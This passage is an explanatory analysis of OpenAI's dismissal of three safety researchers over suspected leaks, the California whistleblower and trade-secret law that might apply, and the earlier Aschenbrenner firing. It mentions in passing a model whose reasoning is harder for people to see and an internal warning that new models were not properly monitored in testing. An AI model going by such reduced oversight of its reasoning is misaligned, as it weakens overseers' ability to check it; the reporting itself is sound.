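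OpenAI fired the three researchers after searching for the source of a suspected leak. On September 1 The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design was said to improve its performance while making its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation. That month the company's security team called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the messages were set to disappear. The company suspected the three of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, who had investigated the attack with METR's staff.

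OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, but it has not said publicly what they were.

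The researchers deny giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company, and deny being the source for The Information. Korbak says the company told him, but not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says she was told that she had opened an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting, and that nobody removed it when she told the IT department she no longer needed it. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Their joint letter says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before he shared it.

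So at least two of them say they heard different reasons. One would expect that if OpenAI found several unrelated violations, but also if it had already decided to dismiss them and was looking for grounds. An outsider can't tell which happened without the underlying evidence.

The questions that courts ask about copied documents are a useful guide to what is missing.

| Question | What is public | What is not public |
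|---|---|---|
| What did they share? | OpenAI suspected them of sharing model designs; they deny sharing anything confidential | The messages and any documents |
| How much? | Almost nothing | The number of messages, and whether any files were attached |
| How did they get it? | Korbak and Balesni worked on the investigation; Wang says the company had given her access to the email account | What Wang read and why, and whether anyone exceeded their access |
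| Who received it? | Korbak dealt with METR; the phone searches concerned chats with Greenblatt | What OpenAI had allowed METR and Redwood to see, and whether the chats were part of the investigation |
| Why did they share it? | They say they wanted more openness about safety | Whether they suspected a violation of law |
| Could they have done it another way? | OpenAI had an official working relationship with METR | Whether they had permission to use Signal, and what they had told their managers |

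The disappearing messages are weak evidence for either side, because many people who work on sensitive subjects use them routinely and a leaker might too. They make the researchers' denial harder to verify, though the recipients might remember or have kept what they received.

California generally forbids employers from asking for employees' personal messages, except when the employer reasonably believes the messages are relevant to a misconduct investigation. That exception might well cover a search for leaked designs. But an employee's phone may also contain messages to her lawyer or a regulator, and OpenAI's staff may be less willing to send such messages after these searches.

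### Why an evaluator is not a regulator

Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, which is a strong defense against a charge of leaking. A company that invites an evaluator in agrees to show it some confidential information. If Korbak shared only what OpenAI had approved, he disclosed nothing improperly and needed no immunity. If he shared more, he has little legal protection, because METR is neither a government official nor a lawyer.

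The law can override an employer's wishes when an employee reports to a regulator, but an employee who talks to an evaluator normally needs the employer's permission, so a dispute over what she said is about what that permission covered. For example, an OpenAI employee could tell the Attorney General about a suspected violation of SB 53 even if the company had ordered her not to, but she could be fired for telling METR the same thing.

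This difference makes sense because a regulator has legal duties about how it handles secrets, and can order a company to produce records or take it to court. An evaluator has only its agreement with the developer, and its main power is to publish. But in the Hugging Face case, METR and Redwood's investigators supplied much of what the public knows. OpenAI itself relied on their work. According to a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, the company pointed to their research assessments when Congress asked about the attack.

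That response suggests an argument, which would probably fail, under the trade secret immunity, which also covers disclosures that reach an official "indirectly". If OpenAI expected lawmakers to read the investigators' findings, information given to the investigators may have been on its way to the government. But METR made its report public, so it didn't pass the information on in confidence, and nothing public shows that the three researchers shared anything to report a violation of law.

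Their best retaliation claim, if they have one, may concern what they said inside OpenAI. According to Free Press Journal, the Wall Street Journal described them as having campaigned internally to keep the workings of AI systems visible. General advocacy isn't a protected disclosure, but section 1102.5 could protect a message in which one of them told a manager that a less readable model would break the company's published safety framework. SB 53 might protect a warning to a manager about a catastrophic danger, since all three worked on safety and some or all were probably covered employees. OpenAI would then have to show, to California's high standard of proof, that it would have dismissed the person over the handling of information alone.

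None of the three is known to have sued. The lawsuit that the California Attorney General filed against OpenAI in November isn't a retaliation claim. The researchers have about a year from their dismissal to complain to California's Labor Commissioner, so they could still file a claim.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI on October 29. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked what they had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to fire them. They wanted answers by November 13, but OpenAI isn't known to have published any. These are the right questions, but the company would be reluctant to answer them in full if the information really was sensitive.

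The lawmakers' letter also describes a warning that would be much easier to classify. Citing the New York Times, it says that two OpenAI employees told executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The employees gave no secrets to an outsider, so if OpenAI had fired them for the warning, a court would not have had to decide whether they had leaked anything. It would still have had to decide whether they had reported a violation or a serious enough danger.

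### Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling future AI systems. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* repeated The Information's report that he and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, were fired over confidential information.

Aschenbrenner disputes that he leaked anything. According to Free Press Journal, he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In a podcast interview that June, he said the document was about preparing for very advanced AI and that he had checked it for sensitive material before sending it. He said that when he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for such systems by 2027 or 2028, which he considered public knowledge.

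He also said he had earlier sent a memo to members of OpenAI's board, telling them that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. By his account, OpenAI gave him a formal warning for sending it and later told him the memo was a major reason for firing him instead of warning him again. OpenAI told the New York Times that his concerns did not lead to his departure, and disagreed with his description of its security.

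A court would need to treat the document and the memo separately. He sent the document to people outside the company, so it raises the same questions as the Signal chats. The memo stayed inside the company, and in it he warned of the kind of theft that S.1792 was later written to address. But section 1102.5 would have protected the memo in 2024 only if he reasonably believed that the weak security broke a law, and SB 53 did not yet exist. Sharing the document with outsiders also gave OpenAI a reason to dismiss him that didn't depend on the memo, whether or not it was the real reason.
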